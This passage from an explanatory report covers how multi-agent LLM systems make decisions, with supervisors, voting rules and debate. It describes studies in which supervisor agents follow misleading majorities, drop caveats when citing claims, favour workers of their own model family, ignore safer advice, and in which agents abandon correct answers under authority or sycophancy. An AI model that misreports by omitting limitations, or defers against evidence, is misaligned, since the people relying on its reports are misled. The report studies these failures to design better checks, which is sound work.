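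The reviews did not cause all of these decisions, since the models disagreed with the conference 31% of the time when they saw only the paper, compared with 48% when they also saw the misleading majority. The difference was zero for Claude Opus 5 and 47 percentage points for GLM-5.3. The conference's decision is also an imperfect measure of a paper's quality. In a smaller test with 30 papers and four models, supervisors followed larger majorities more often. They followed a generic majority 28% of the time when it was two to one, 53% at three to one and 62% at four to one. Removing the reviewers' numerical scores made little difference.

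The supervisors also dropped caveats. In the parliamentary test, each of two witnesses made a claim with two limitations, such as a small sample or a short time period. When supervisors cited these claims, they left out both limitations in 20% to 65% of citations, depending on the model. These rates are uncertain, because three human annotators who checked a sample put the share anywhere from 14% to 85%. In code review, the same kind of omission could turn "I found no flaw, but I did not check the login code" into "no flaw found".

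### Telling supervisors their duties

Xie and colleagues repeated the tests with a prompt that listed the supervisor's duties, such as judging reviews by their evidence instead of counting votes. The table shows how often each model made the two common mistakes with and without this list.

| Model | Followed generic majority: plain prompt | With duties | Dropped both limitations: plain prompt | With duties |
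|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20% | 19% | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% | 34% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 47% | 30% | 44% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50% | 36% | 45% | 33% |
| GLM-5.3 | 71% | 33% | 57% | 34% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 43% | 23% | 65% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% | 27% | 60% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38% | 29% | 48% | 29% |
| All eight | 48% | 28% | 47% | 33% |

The list of duties helped most models, but it also made supervisors more likely to reject sound advice. When a majority gave specific arguments for the conference's real decision, supervisors' agreement with that majority fell from 99% to 91%. On these averages, the duties bring supervisors closer to the conference's decisions only if more than about 29% of majorities are misleading. A company could still choose to use the duties when misleading majorities are less common than that, if its main concern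 is a majority that wrongly approves something dangerous.

General capability was a poor predictor of which models would do well. GLM-5.3 ranked third of the eight on an independent capability index but had the worst combined score on RI-Bench with the plain prompt. A company should therefore test a supervisor on reports with known flaws before trusting its decisions.

Adding a second supervisor changed very little. In the conference test, one agent wrote a recommendation and another, with access to the same paper and reviews, made the final decision. In the misleading-majority cases, the second agent agreed with the first in 933 of 944 episodes. Even when it was prompted to override recommendations based only on vote counts, it agreed in 891 of 939. The test cannot show whether the second agent deferred to the first or reached the same view on its own.

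Either way, the extra level provided little protection. In the earlier example with five parts, a second supervisor that independently caught 75% of the remaining errors would reduce the failure rate from 12% to 3%. One that changed only about 1% of decisions could lower it by at most about one percentage point.

RI-Bench did not include a comparable group without a hierarchy, so it cannot show that the hierarchy caused these mistakes. The supervisors also could not ask the workers questions, and asking might have helped them tell generic opinions from informed ones.

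### Judging the point of disagreement

A supervisor that reads every argument does not necessarily beat a majority vote. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, compared the two using four multi-agent systems' answers to mathematics and general knowledge questions. Averaged over the four systems and four tests, majority voting was right 56.3% of the time, and a judge that read the agents' full answers was right 55.8% of the time.

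Their own method, AgentAuditor, reached 59.5%. It asks the judge to examine only the points where the agents' reasoning diverges:

1. Software splits each agent's reasoning into short steps.
2. It merges steps with similar meanings, which produces a tree. Agents share a branch while their reasoning matches and separate where it differs.
3. At each split, the judge reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, then picks the branch with the better evidence.
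4. The chosen branches lead to a final answer. The system can also keep several branches open, so that one early misjudgement does not eliminate the right answer.

The table shows how often each method was right on school mathematics problems, depending on whether the majority had the correct answer or only a minority did.

| Method | Majority correct | Only a minority correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% |
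| Judge reading full answers | 89.6% | 6.7% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% |

The ordinary judge overturned about 10% of correct majorities and sided with few correct minorities. At these rates, it would beat a vote only if the majority were wrong in more than 61% of such cases, compared with 4% for AgentAuditor. The ordinary judge did much better on harder competition problems, where it sided with 73% of correct minorities but overturned 17% of correct majorities.

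These experiments used small models from 2024. On the school problems, AgentAuditor's advantage over voting shrank to between 0.4 and 0.7 percentage points with the strongest of them, which already answered over 92% correctly. AgentAuditor's judge was also trained on cases where a branch's popularity did not indicate whether it was correct, so the tree may not account for all of the improvement.

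The method is still a useful model for code review. A company can ask its supervisor to settle the specific point on which two reviews differ, such as whether a function checks the user's permissions, instead of asking which review is better. Such a question is closer to the checkable errors that supervisors handled well in RI-Bench. The method also used 45% less text per question than having a judge read the full answers.

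### What else can influence a judge

Language models that judge other agents' work can favour an answer because of its position in the prompt or its length. They can also favour the answer with the most supporters, which AgentAuditor's training aimed to reduce. Order and length probably do not explain the tendency to follow the majority in RI-Bench, because the generic and specific reviews were almost equally long and putting the dissenting review first made only a small difference.

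Xie and colleagues cite experiments in which the label a model gave depended partly on how someone would use that label. A supervisor may therefore be less strict if it is told that a rejection will delay a launch.

Supervisors also tend to favour workers from their own model family. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, studied eight models that each coordinated four workers. In teams that mixed model families, the worker from the supervisor's own family got a share of the tasks about 20 percentage points above an even split. Changing only the family names shown to the supervisor also changed whose advice it sought and acted on.

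These results show that a supervisor can receive good advice and ignore it. When supervisors consulted all four workers and one recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available in 84% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25%. Mao and colleagues had set up one worker in each task to give risky advice, so the results don't show how often ordinary teams go wrong.

Hiding the workers' identities helped most consistently of the three remedies that Mao and colleagues tested, but it also hides any real difference in reliability that a model's name would reveal. A company could instead give the supervisor each worker's error rate on past cases, without the name. To limit other biases, it could hide the vote count and have the supervisor judge the same reports in two different orders. If the verdict changes with the order, the supervisor has not settled the disagreement.

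### When everything depends on one agent

Workers usually cannot reverse a supervisor's faulty decision, although the supervisor can discard a faulty worker's report. Reid and colleagues warn that a supervisor's weaknesses can become bottlenecks for the whole system. If it divides the task badly or picks the wrong worker, the others can seldom compensate because they rarely see the full task. Its authority may also affect what they report.

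Reid and colleagues also describe how an error can spread when no one checks a report. In their hypothetical example, a forecasting agent reads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units", and a purchasing agent orders materials for ten times the real demand. A supervisor that compares the forecast with past sales would probably notice the error, but one that passes the forecast on without checking it would make it look as if someone had.

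The supervisor's error rate also limits the accuracy of the final decision. If a majority vote of five independent reviewers is right 94.2% of the time, a supervisor that makes the final decision and is wrong 10% of the time lowers accuracy to 90%. But if the reviewers' errors are correlated enough that their majority is wrong 14% of the time, the same supervisor raises accuracy from 86% to 90%. A supervisor is therefore most useful when workers share blind spots and it has evidence that they lack.

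The supervisor's authority also affects which changes the system accepts. Suppose the five reviewers, who each approve 80% of good changes and 25% of bad ones, are joined by a supervisor that is as accurate as one of them and errs independently. If a change needs both a majority and the supervisor's approval, the system accepts 75% of good changes and 2.6% of bad ones. If the supervisor can overrule the majority in either direction and relies only on its own judgement, the system accepts 80% of good changes and 25% of bad ones. Where false acceptances do serious harm, a supervisor should be able to block a change but not to force one through.

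Even the blocking supervisor adds little here, because requiring approval from four of the five reviewers gives similar results without it. That rule accepts 73.7% of good changes and 1.6% of bad ones. A supervisor is worth adding only if it does something the reviewers did not, such as running the code.

Kim and colleagues found that on web research, strong workers under a weak supervisor did better than weak workers under a strong one, for all three companies' models. Finding the right information probably mattered more on that task than choosing between reports. The supervisor's ability is likely to matter more in code review, where it may have to decide whether an objection is sound.

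A company can make a supervisor's mistakes easier to find by keeping the workers' original reports with each decision. It can also require the supervisor to quote all the objections it overruled and give the evidence against each one. Software can check that the quotations are exact and complete, and a person can then review the most serious objections without rereading everything.

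## What a supervisor's authority does to the agents below

When a supervisor doubts a worker's output, sending it back is safer than rewriting it only if a worker that was right is willing to disagree, explain why, and leave its work unchanged.

### Two opposed predictions

Organisation theory suggests that authority can help. In a model by the management researchers Kocak, Levinthal and Puranam, members of a flat team influence one another equally and drift towards a vague average of their views. A leader with a stable opinion gives the team something definite to agree on, so it decides faster and takes a sharper position. But the team may settle on a mediocre answer and stop looking for a better one.

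Research on language models suggests that worker agents will comply with a supervisor even when it hasn't persuaded them. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and the resulting models tend to give in when an authority corrects them (sycophancy). They also tend to write safer, more hedged text under repeated criticism, which suggests that a supervisor that demands revisions will get blander work.

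### The Leiden experiment

Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) of Leiden University tested these predictions against each other in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*. Teams of five agents wrote business reports about gaming laptops. A Researcher collected specifications and customer reviews, an Analyst looked for patterns, a Writer drafted the report, a Critic checked it and a Manager passed the work along. The Manager could only comment in the flat team, but in the hierarchical team it could reject any worker's output and order a revision, up to twice per report.

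Each team wrote one report on each of 43 laptops, for 86 runs in total. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were randomly assigned to the roles, with the same assignment for both reports on a laptop. All five models then graded every report from 1 to 5 on utility (practical advice, explanation of causes and strategic depth) and clarity (structure, coherence and conciseness).

| Average per report | Flat team | Hierarchical team |
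|---|---|---|
| Utility | 4.72 | 4.62 |
| Writing clarity | about 4.45 | about 4.36 |
| Length in words | 1,036 | 1,046 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 words | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Tokens (word fragments) processed | 49,370 | 74,781 |
| Running time | 210 seconds | 282 seconds |

The flat team did better on both measures of quality, with a Cohen's d of 0.42 for utility and 0.34 for clarity. Cohen's d here is the average difference within a pair divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, a d of 0.42 means the flat team wrote the more useful report for about two laptops in three. The hierarchical team's reports used 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", and took 51.5% more tokens to produce.

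The revisions seem to be responsible. The hierarchical Writer's first draft did not differ measurably from the flat team's report in hedging, length or variety of vocabulary. In the 31 runs where the Writer revised, the second draft had about two more hedging words per 1,000 than the first. Half of the revised drafts kept at least 88% of the previous text, and none was a substantial rewrite. The Writer mostly kept its analysis but softened the claims and added qualifications.

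Each revision the Manager ordered, from any worker, was associated with a 0.14-point drop in clarity. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of drafts, because the Manager chose what to send back and may have chosen the worst work. Excluding the three runs in which the Manager tried to order a third revision also halves the drop. In the 11 runs where the Manager never used its power, the hierarchical reports scored slightly higher than the flat ones, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

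### How far the Leiden result goes

The differences are small, about 0.09 points on a five-point scale for both utility and clarity. They depend on AI judges that often disagreed about how good a report was. The utility result holds whichever judge is left out, but the clarity result loses statistical significance if any one of three judges is left out. Two people compared the reports for 20 laptops without knowing which team wrote which. Ignoring one tie, they preferred the flat team's report in 21 of 39 choices, which is close to an even split. One preferred it in 14 of 20 pairs and the other in 7 of 19.

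The extra hedging may not be a fault either. Some laptops had as few as five customer reviews, so a careful analyst might well write "may". Agachan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell honest uncertainty from evasion by counting such words, and the judges may have penalised caution that a buyer would want.

Besides having the power to send work back, the hierarchical Manager read the team's whole record after every step, while the flat Manager saw only the latest output. The extra information should have helped the hierarchical team, so it probably doesn't explain that team's lower scores, but a long record may have given the Manager more to object to.

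A stricter check after the main analysis found that 85 of the 86 reports gave every listed specification correctly, so a Manager could do almost nothing to improve their factual accuracy. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a supervisor demands changes to work that is already good. A supervisor faced with unsafe code might have much more to contribute.

### Titles and deference

An agent can influence others through its title alone, even if it has no power to reject their work. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* with five agents that handled a medical case in sequence. The first added risk scores, and the second recommended the treatment that clinical guidelines support. The researchers instructed the third, which played a senior clinician, to distrust "paper data" and recommend a wrong plan. The fourth checked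 for allergies, dosing errors and anything else that would rule a treatment out completely, and the fifth wrote the final plan.

In ten runs, the final plan followed the guidelines every time. In ten more, the researchers told the last two agents that the clinician was highly experienced, while warning them that authorities can be wrong. All ten ended with the wrong plan. Experience is a reason to give an opinion some weight, but here it overrode a correct analysis already in the record. The test used one scripted pipeline, so it can't show how common such reversals are. The fourth agent was also told to stick to procedural checks, so it had little basis for opposing a plan that was merely inferior.

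Titles can also make the agents that hold them more stubborn. *Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) studied two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, in ChatEval, a system in which agents discuss which of two texts is better. An agent labelled "General Public" talked for 12 turns with an agent that had one of nine titles. On one set of texts, GPT-4o's "General Public" agent moved towards the titled agent's first verdict within four turns. Agreement rose by about 8 percentage points when the title suggested expertise or personal respect, such as "expert" or "mentor", but by only about 2 points when it named a formal position, such as "judge" or "foreman".

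The researchers then took conversations between two ordinary agents and changed only the second agent's title. The second GPT-4o agent's first verdict matched the first speaker's 91% of the time without a title and 54% to 74% of the time with one. Choi, Kwon and colleagues conclude that authority works mainly because the titled agent keeps its position while the other agent gives way. A titled agent that rated both texts equally, as GPT-4o's often did, did not have this influence. The task has no correct answers, so the study can't show whether the titles made decisions worse.

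Giving one agent a title may make other agents more likely to abandon correct answers. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) reports an experiment in which four small models from 2023 and 2024 answered questions with known answers, saw six simulated colleagues' answers and could then change their own. When the colleagues were divided, the models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers. This rose to 20.6% when one colleague had a title such as "team leader", and the models also corrected slightly fewer of their mistakes. Titles mattered much less than agreement among the colleagues.

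### Inside small models

In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) studied what an authority's opinion does inside three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. They took questions from medical licensing exams and added a hint that a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician favoured a particular wrong answer.

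The higher the person's rank, the more often the models followed a wrong hint. When a physician gave a wrong hint on questions the models had answered correctly without one, Llama 3.1 was correct 15% of the time, Qwen3 29% and Gemma 2 34%. The same hint from a first-year student had almost no effect. Nobody had told the models how to rank these people, so they must have learned the ranking in training.

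A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can estimate which answer it favours at each one. The physician's hint made little difference until a fairly late layer, where the probability of the correct answer dropped sharply and the model began to favour the hinted answer. The researchers also trained small classifiers to identify the correct answer from the model's internal activity. For Gemma, on the questions where it chose the hinted answer, the classifiers' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

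Joswin and colleagues describe this as erasure of the correct answer, but the evidence does not establish erasure, because the classifiers were trained on activity without hints and might miss knowledge stored in another form. In one example, Gemma's step-by-step reasoning concluded that a diabetic patient's urine would be low in bicarbonate, but its final answer was the physician's, which listed bicarbonate as high. The relevant knowledge was evidently still present but did not determine the answer. Asking a worker to explain its reasoning therefore does not ensure that its answer follows from the explanation.

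Removing the effect from inside the model also looks difficult. The researchers reproduced most of the changed answers by adding the internal change that a hint had caused on the same question, but adding the average of these changes across questions did almost nothing. Larger models may behave differently, especially when they can reason before answering.

### When layered teams do better

Other experiments favour hierarchy. In *OrgAgent*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) organised agents like a company. A top layer of executives planned the work and assigned skills, a middle layer drafted and reviewed the answer, and a bottom layer put it into its final form. They compared this hierarchy with a flat team that had the same roles but discussed everything as peers. The table gives both scores out of 100, with the flat team first.

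| Model | MuSiQue: combining facts from several passages | SQuAD 2.0: answering from a passage, or declining | MuSR: reasoning about long stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 50.3 → 69.0 | 28.8 → 63.4 | 62.5 → 64.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.4 → 57.6 | 31.1 → 63.1 | 69.0 → 59.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.6 → 32.6 | 28.2 → 44.8 | 37.4 → 34.0 |

The layered teams also used 46% to 79% fewer tokens. Part of their lead on SQuAD 2.0 came from declining questions that the passage could not answer. They declined 19% to 37% of these, while flat teams declined almost none. This is encouraging where false acceptances are harmful, although the layered teams still answered most of the questions they should have declined.

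However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of authority, because the layered system also changed who spoke to whom, how long the agents talked and how they divided the work. Seven peers talking at once may have produced confusion that any clear sequence of steps would have avoided.

*Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2025) found the opposite with small models. Flat teams discussed a question and then voted, while in hierarchical teams a leader gave instructions and made the final decision, even against the majority. The flat teams scored about 9.5 percentage points higher on common-sense questions and 5.9 points higher on questions that need several steps of reasoning. On two tests of social judgement, the difference was not statistically significant.

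Sometimes a hierarchy changes very little. Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours. In one version of the prompt, it named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. This made little difference compared with prescribing teams or letting agents form their own, and all the games were bad. The choice of model mattered much more. Groups of 80 agents running the older Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of code changes and left most of them unresolved, while newer models resolved most of theirs. Taking assignments from a chief executive is different from having finished work rejected, so this result does little to answer the Leiden team's question.

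In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026), groups of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents reviewed a software specification with three planted flaws. Every group found at least one flaw, whether it had a visible leader, a hidden coordinator or no leader. The flaws were so easy to find that the test could hardly have shown an advantage for any structure.

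### Does authority help when the supervisor can check?

Agachan and colleagues propose a rule that might reconcile these results: the power to send work back pays off when the supervisor can verify something, and does harm when it can only give an opinion. A simple calculation shows why this could be true. Let q be the share of drafts that are faulty, h the share of those that the supervisor catches and the worker repairs, and f the share of sound drafts that the supervisor wrongly sends back. Let c be the chance that a worker gives in to a wrong objection and spoils its draft. The change in the share of sound drafts is then

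q × h − (1 − q) × f × c.

Suppose 10% of code changes are faulty, and the supervisor gets 75% of those repaired but also objects to 10% of the sound ones. If the worker always gives in, then out of 100 changes, 7.5 faulty ones are repaired and 9 sound ones are spoiled. If the supervisor may object only when a test fails, and this cuts wrong objections to 1% of sound changes, only 0.9 are spoiled. Without that rule, a worker that resists two-thirds of wrong objections would reduce the number spoiled from 9 to 3. Requiring a failed test therefore matters most when workers are compliant.

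The evidence for the rule is mixed. The Leiden experiment supports the half about opinions, but it could not show that authority helps when facts are checkable, because specifications were almost perfect in both teams. OrgAgent's gains on SQuAD 2.0 fit that claim better, since a reviewer can compare an answer with the passage.

The flat teams' lead on common-sense questions is consistent with the rule. Those questions have answer keys, but only the researchers had them, and the leader could check an answer no better than its subordinates could. Whether a supervisor helps therefore depends on whether it has a test, a document or a tool that can show a worker to be wrong, rather than on whether the benchmark has correct answers.

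A result that anyone can check is not always enough for a supervised team to do well. In Kim and colleagues' Minecraft tasks, anyone could check whether the team had built the right object, yet supervised teams did much worse than a single agent because the work was hard to divide. As a next step, Agachan and colleagues suggest testing the rule directly by keeping the team the same and varying only whether a failed check or the Manager's judgement triggers a revision.

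For a company with five code reviewers, compliance is most dangerous when a reviewer withdraws a sound objection because the supervisor questioned it. The company can record each verdict before the supervisor responds, and let the supervisor ask for more evidence but not order a change of vote. A reviewer that switches from "reject" to "approve" should have to name the test result or line of code that changed its verdict.

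## Voting again until one answer leads

When a vote is close, a company can ask for more votes instead of leaving the decision to a supervisor. The agents do not see one another's answers, so they cannot give in to a superior or the majority. The company only has to decide when to stop collecting votes.

### A lead of k votes

A simple rule is to keep drawing votes until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. (Here k is a lead, whereas in a k-of-n rule it is a number of approvals.) Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each new vote is right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the right answer wins is then

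1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

This is because each series of votes that the right answer wins can be paired with one that the wrong answer wins, by swapping the right and wrong votes. The first series has k more right votes than wrong ones, and the second has k more wrong votes than right ones, so the first is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely. This ratio is the same for every pair, so the right answer is also that many times as likely as the wrong one to win overall.

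The average number of votes follows from a similar argument. Each vote adds 2p − 1 to the right answer's lead on average. If the right answer wins with probability P, its final lead averages k × (2P − 1), because it ends k votes ahead or k votes behind. The average number of votes is therefore

k × (2P − 1) / (2p − 1).

At p = 0.8, a lead of three gives the right answer 98.5% of the time, which may be enough for a single decision. But if a task has 1,000 steps and one wrong step spoils everything after it, the same lead would get all 1,000 steps right about twice in ten million attempts.

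| Lead required | Right on one step | Right on all 1,000 steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | practically never | 1 |
| 3 | 98.5% | 0.00002% | 4.8 |
| 5 | 99.90% | 37.7% | 8.3 |
| 7 | 99.994% | 94.1% | 11.7 |
| 9 | 99.9996% | 99.6% | 15.0 |

Each extra vote of lead divides the error rate by about four, so the lead only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a million steps, a lead of 14 gives the same 99.6% chance of getting every step right and takes about 23 votes per step.

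### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald developed the general method behind this rule in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). His test starts with the odds between two hypotheses, updates them after every observation, and stops when they pass an upper or lower limit. At p = 0.8, each vote for an answer multiplies its odds by four, and each vote against it divides them by four. Opposing votes cancel, so only the lead matters. A lead of nine gives odds of 4^9, or 262,144 to 1.

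In *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test. For example, stopping once one answer leads by nine votes might take 15 votes on average, where an equally reliable majority vote of fixed size would need 45. If the majority vote stopped as soon as the leader could not be overtaken, as Liu and colleagues did with their panel of nine models, it would use about 29 on average.

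The two limits can also differ, which is useful when false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. Suppose reviewers are right 80% of the time about both good and bad code changes. A company could approve a change once approvals lead by five votes and reject it once rejections lead by two. It would then accept 0.09% of bad changes and reject 6.2% of good ones. If it required a lead of three for either decision, both error rates would be 1.5%.

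These figures hold only if the votes are independent. Li and Hai found that one model gives nearly identical verdicts when it judges the same finished work repeatedly, so the company would need a different reviewer for each vote and would soon run out.

### A million steps without an error

The best-known use of the rule is MAKER, a system from the technology company Cognizant. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models of the time usually failed beyond five or six disks when they had to write out the whole solution alone.

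MAKER works as follows:

1. Each agent makes a single move. It receives the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns the next move and the position that results.
2. Several agents work on the same move, and the system accepts an answer once it is three votes ahead of every other.
3. The system discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again.

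All the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, and the system completed every move correctly. In short replies, the model was wrong on roughly one move in 1,000, so one agent per move would probably have failed within a few thousand moves. According to the formula, a lead of three at that error rate gives a 99.9% chance of getting every move right and takes only slightly more than three votes per move.

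Discarding suspicious replies mainly reduced shared errors. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, but they were too rare to change the average error rate much. The first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, and discarding badly formatted replies made this less common.

The hardest move took 18 votes. Some agents mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and put disk 13 on top of disk 2, which is illegal. In the two wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues print, the agents chose this move but gave different resulting positions, so MAKER counted them as separate answers. Had the positions matched, the wrong votes would have added up and made the result closer. A few lines of ordinary code could have rejected both replies as illegal, and where such a check exists, it takes less computation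 and is more reliable than extra votes.

MAKER's success was a single full run on a very regular puzzle, with the strategy supplied in advance. An ordinary program can also solve the puzzle, though Meyerson and colleagues chose it to test whether models can carry out long instructions. In a preliminary extension to multiplication, agents also proposed and voted on ways to split the problem. With enough votes, the system solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.

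### One hard step can ruin the whole task

If p, the probability that a single vote is right, is below one half, requiring a longer lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win. At p = 0.4, the winning answer is right 22.9% of the time with a required lead of three and only 2.5% of the time with a lead of nine, which also takes about 43 votes to reach. With more than two possible answers, as in plurality voting, extra votes do this harm only when a wrong answer is more likely than the right one.

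Suppose p, the chance that a vote is correct, is 0.4 on one step of a 1,000-step task and 0.8 on the other 999. Requiring a longer lead reduces errors on the ordinary steps but makes the wrong answer more likely to win on the hard one. A lead of six votes gives the best odds, and the whole task then succeeds only 6.3% of the time.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found hard steps of this kind in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue checkers on a single row have to change sides. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini the best strategy, asked for one move at a time and accepted a move once it led by three votes. The model solved the puzzle 76% of the time with 11 checkers of each colour, which takes 143 moves, but only 16% of the time with 12 of each colour, which takes 168.

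Task length does not explain this drop. On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate did not exceed 8% on any move. In Checkers Jumping, it was almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few, typically because it miscounted a long row of identical checkers. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers, which might fix the problem with less computation than any voting rule, but they did not test this.

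Their own remedy, also called LEAD, collects several votes on the next move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, the agents predict eight moves ahead, some from the current position and some from the previous one. The system discards predictions that contradict moves already made, counts the next moves implied by the rest, and continues until one answer leads by three. This raised success to 100% with 11 checkers of each colour and 56% with 12, but used about four times as many tokens as plain voting.

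Looking ahead helps because a model may get a move wrong when it starts there but right when it starts earlier. GPT-5.2 got the hardest move of one puzzle right half the time when it started at that move, and every time when it started two moves earlier. But even LEAD's first check can fail. On the puzzle with 17 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2's votes agreed on a wrong answer so often that Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of votes in this check from 17 to 70.

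A low average error rate is therefore not enough. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated error rates on 10,000 random moves, a sample that had a 99% chance of missing any particular move. A company can look for hard steps by testing each kind of step separately, and can treat a step that takes unusually many votes to settle as a warning.

### Small steps and answers that match

MAKER splits tasks into small steps partly so that votes can match. If an agent is right on 80% of steps and has to answer ten at once, it gets all ten right only about 11% of the time, and its wrong answers vary widely. In Meyerson and colleagues' model, grouping steps in tens makes the task cost about seven times as much when the winning answer needs the same lead, because most votes match no other vote.

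Programs and other long answers have the same problem. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that a vote among five samples raised accuracy by only 2 points on a programming test, since correct programs rarely have identical text. On competition mathematics, voting lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 56.7%, which *DIANOIA* attributes to problems the model usually gets wrong. That test has only 30 problems, though, so the drop is a difference of four problems.

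Voting on each step also cannot repair a bad list of steps. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes agents that understand the goal of a long task but leave out a necessary action or put the parts in the wrong order. The task then fails even if every later vote is correct. Less regular work, such as rewriting a large program, probably depends more on planning the steps correctly than the Towers of Hanoi does.

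### Making the votes differ

More votes help only with errors that vary between samples. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) contrast reasoning slips, which do vary, with knowledge gaps, which make every sample fail in the same way. They know of no measure that separates the two in advance. Giving all the agents the same wrong evidence has the same effect as a shared knowledge gap. A large margin can then reflect a single mistake, as Kurni (2026) points out in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*.

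The usual way to vary the draws is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. MAKER used a temperature of zero for the first vote on the first move and 0.1 for later votes. If raising the temperature is not enough, Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each vote so that one unlucky phrasing cannot mislead every agent. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) alternates between reasoning in words and writing a program that computes the answer. Agreement between these two methods is stronger evidence that an answer is correct than agreement between two similar texts.

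Mixing models may be the best option for hard steps, because Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggled with largely different moves. Suppose one model is right 40% of the time on a step and another is right 95% of the time. If the system picks one of them at random for each vote, each vote has a 67.5% chance of being right. The first answer to lead by nine votes is then right 99.9% of the time, compared with 2.5% if the weaker model casts every vote. Pushkin and Abbé suggested combining models but did not test it, and mixing does not help with steps that both models usually get wrong.

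### Stopping early when p is unknown

A rule that requires a fixed lead of three votes stops at 23 to 20 just as it does at 3 to 0. That is correct if p is known, but in practice a close race suggests that the question is hard. A rule from 2023, which *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* also uses, accounts for this by starting from the assumption that every possible split between the two leading answers is equally likely. It then uses the votes to calculate the probability that the leader would stay ahead if voting went on forever. With a threshold of 95%, it stops at 4 to 0, 6 to 1 or 8 to 2, so the lead it requires grows with the number of dissenting votes.

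Lee, Qi and colleagues (2025) object in *ConSol* that checking after every vote makes a convincing lead more likely to appear by chance. They instead applied Wald's test to the two most common answers and compared this with always drawing 40 samples. In five set-ups with OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o mini, the test used 64% to 89% fewer tokens. Accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points and in one case rose by 10.

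Much of this saving probably came from giving up quickly when no answer dominated. In those cases, Lee and colleagues stopped sampling on weak evidence and returned the leading answer, because a leading answer that does not dominate is seldom right and more samples rarely help. That makes sense on a benchmark, where a wrong answer scores no worse than a missing one. When a wrong approval could do serious harm, the system should instead report that the vote did not settle the question.

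*BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds refusal as a possible outcome. Its rule stops early if one answer is clearly ahead, draws the rest of a fixed number of samples if they could settle the answer, and otherwise refuses. With a small model on school mathematics, it drew 22.3% fewer samples than a rule that always takes eight, but refused 18.8% of the questions. A company could send those questions to a stronger model or a person.

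Refusing in this way helps only when no answer clearly leads. If the model's most likely answer is wrong, the rule selects it as confidently as it would a correct one. *CITE* (2026) provides an error guarantee that holds no matter when the voting stops, but this guarantee also covers only whether an answer is the model's most common one.

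## Discussing in rounds before deciding

In a discussion, agents read one another's answers and reasons, which repeated voting alone doesn't show them, and can revise their own. A single agent that spots a flaw may then convince the rest, but a persuasive mistake can spread in the same way.

### How a discussion works

Researchers usually call this multi-agent debate, although the agents often have no opposing sides to defend. The version that Choi and colleagues tested works as follows:

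1. Each agent answers the question independently.
2. The system shows each agent the others' latest responses and its own, and asks it to use them as advice.
3. All agents revise their answers at the same time, which completes one discussion round.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, the majority of the latest answers wins.

Developers vary every step. Agents can speak in turn, and each can read messages from all the others or only a few. The discussion can stop early if all the agents agree. The system can require consensus instead of a final vote, so the agents keep talking until enough of them support one answer. According to Motger and colleagues, every agent in the usual design reads every other agent's full text, remembers only recent rounds and votes at the end.

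### Whose opinion prevails

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot published a model of how a group reaches agreement. Each member starts with a number, such as its estimate of the probability that a code change is unsafe. In every round, each member replaces its number with a weighted average of everyone's, including its own. Each member has its own fixed weights, which set how much each number counts in its average.

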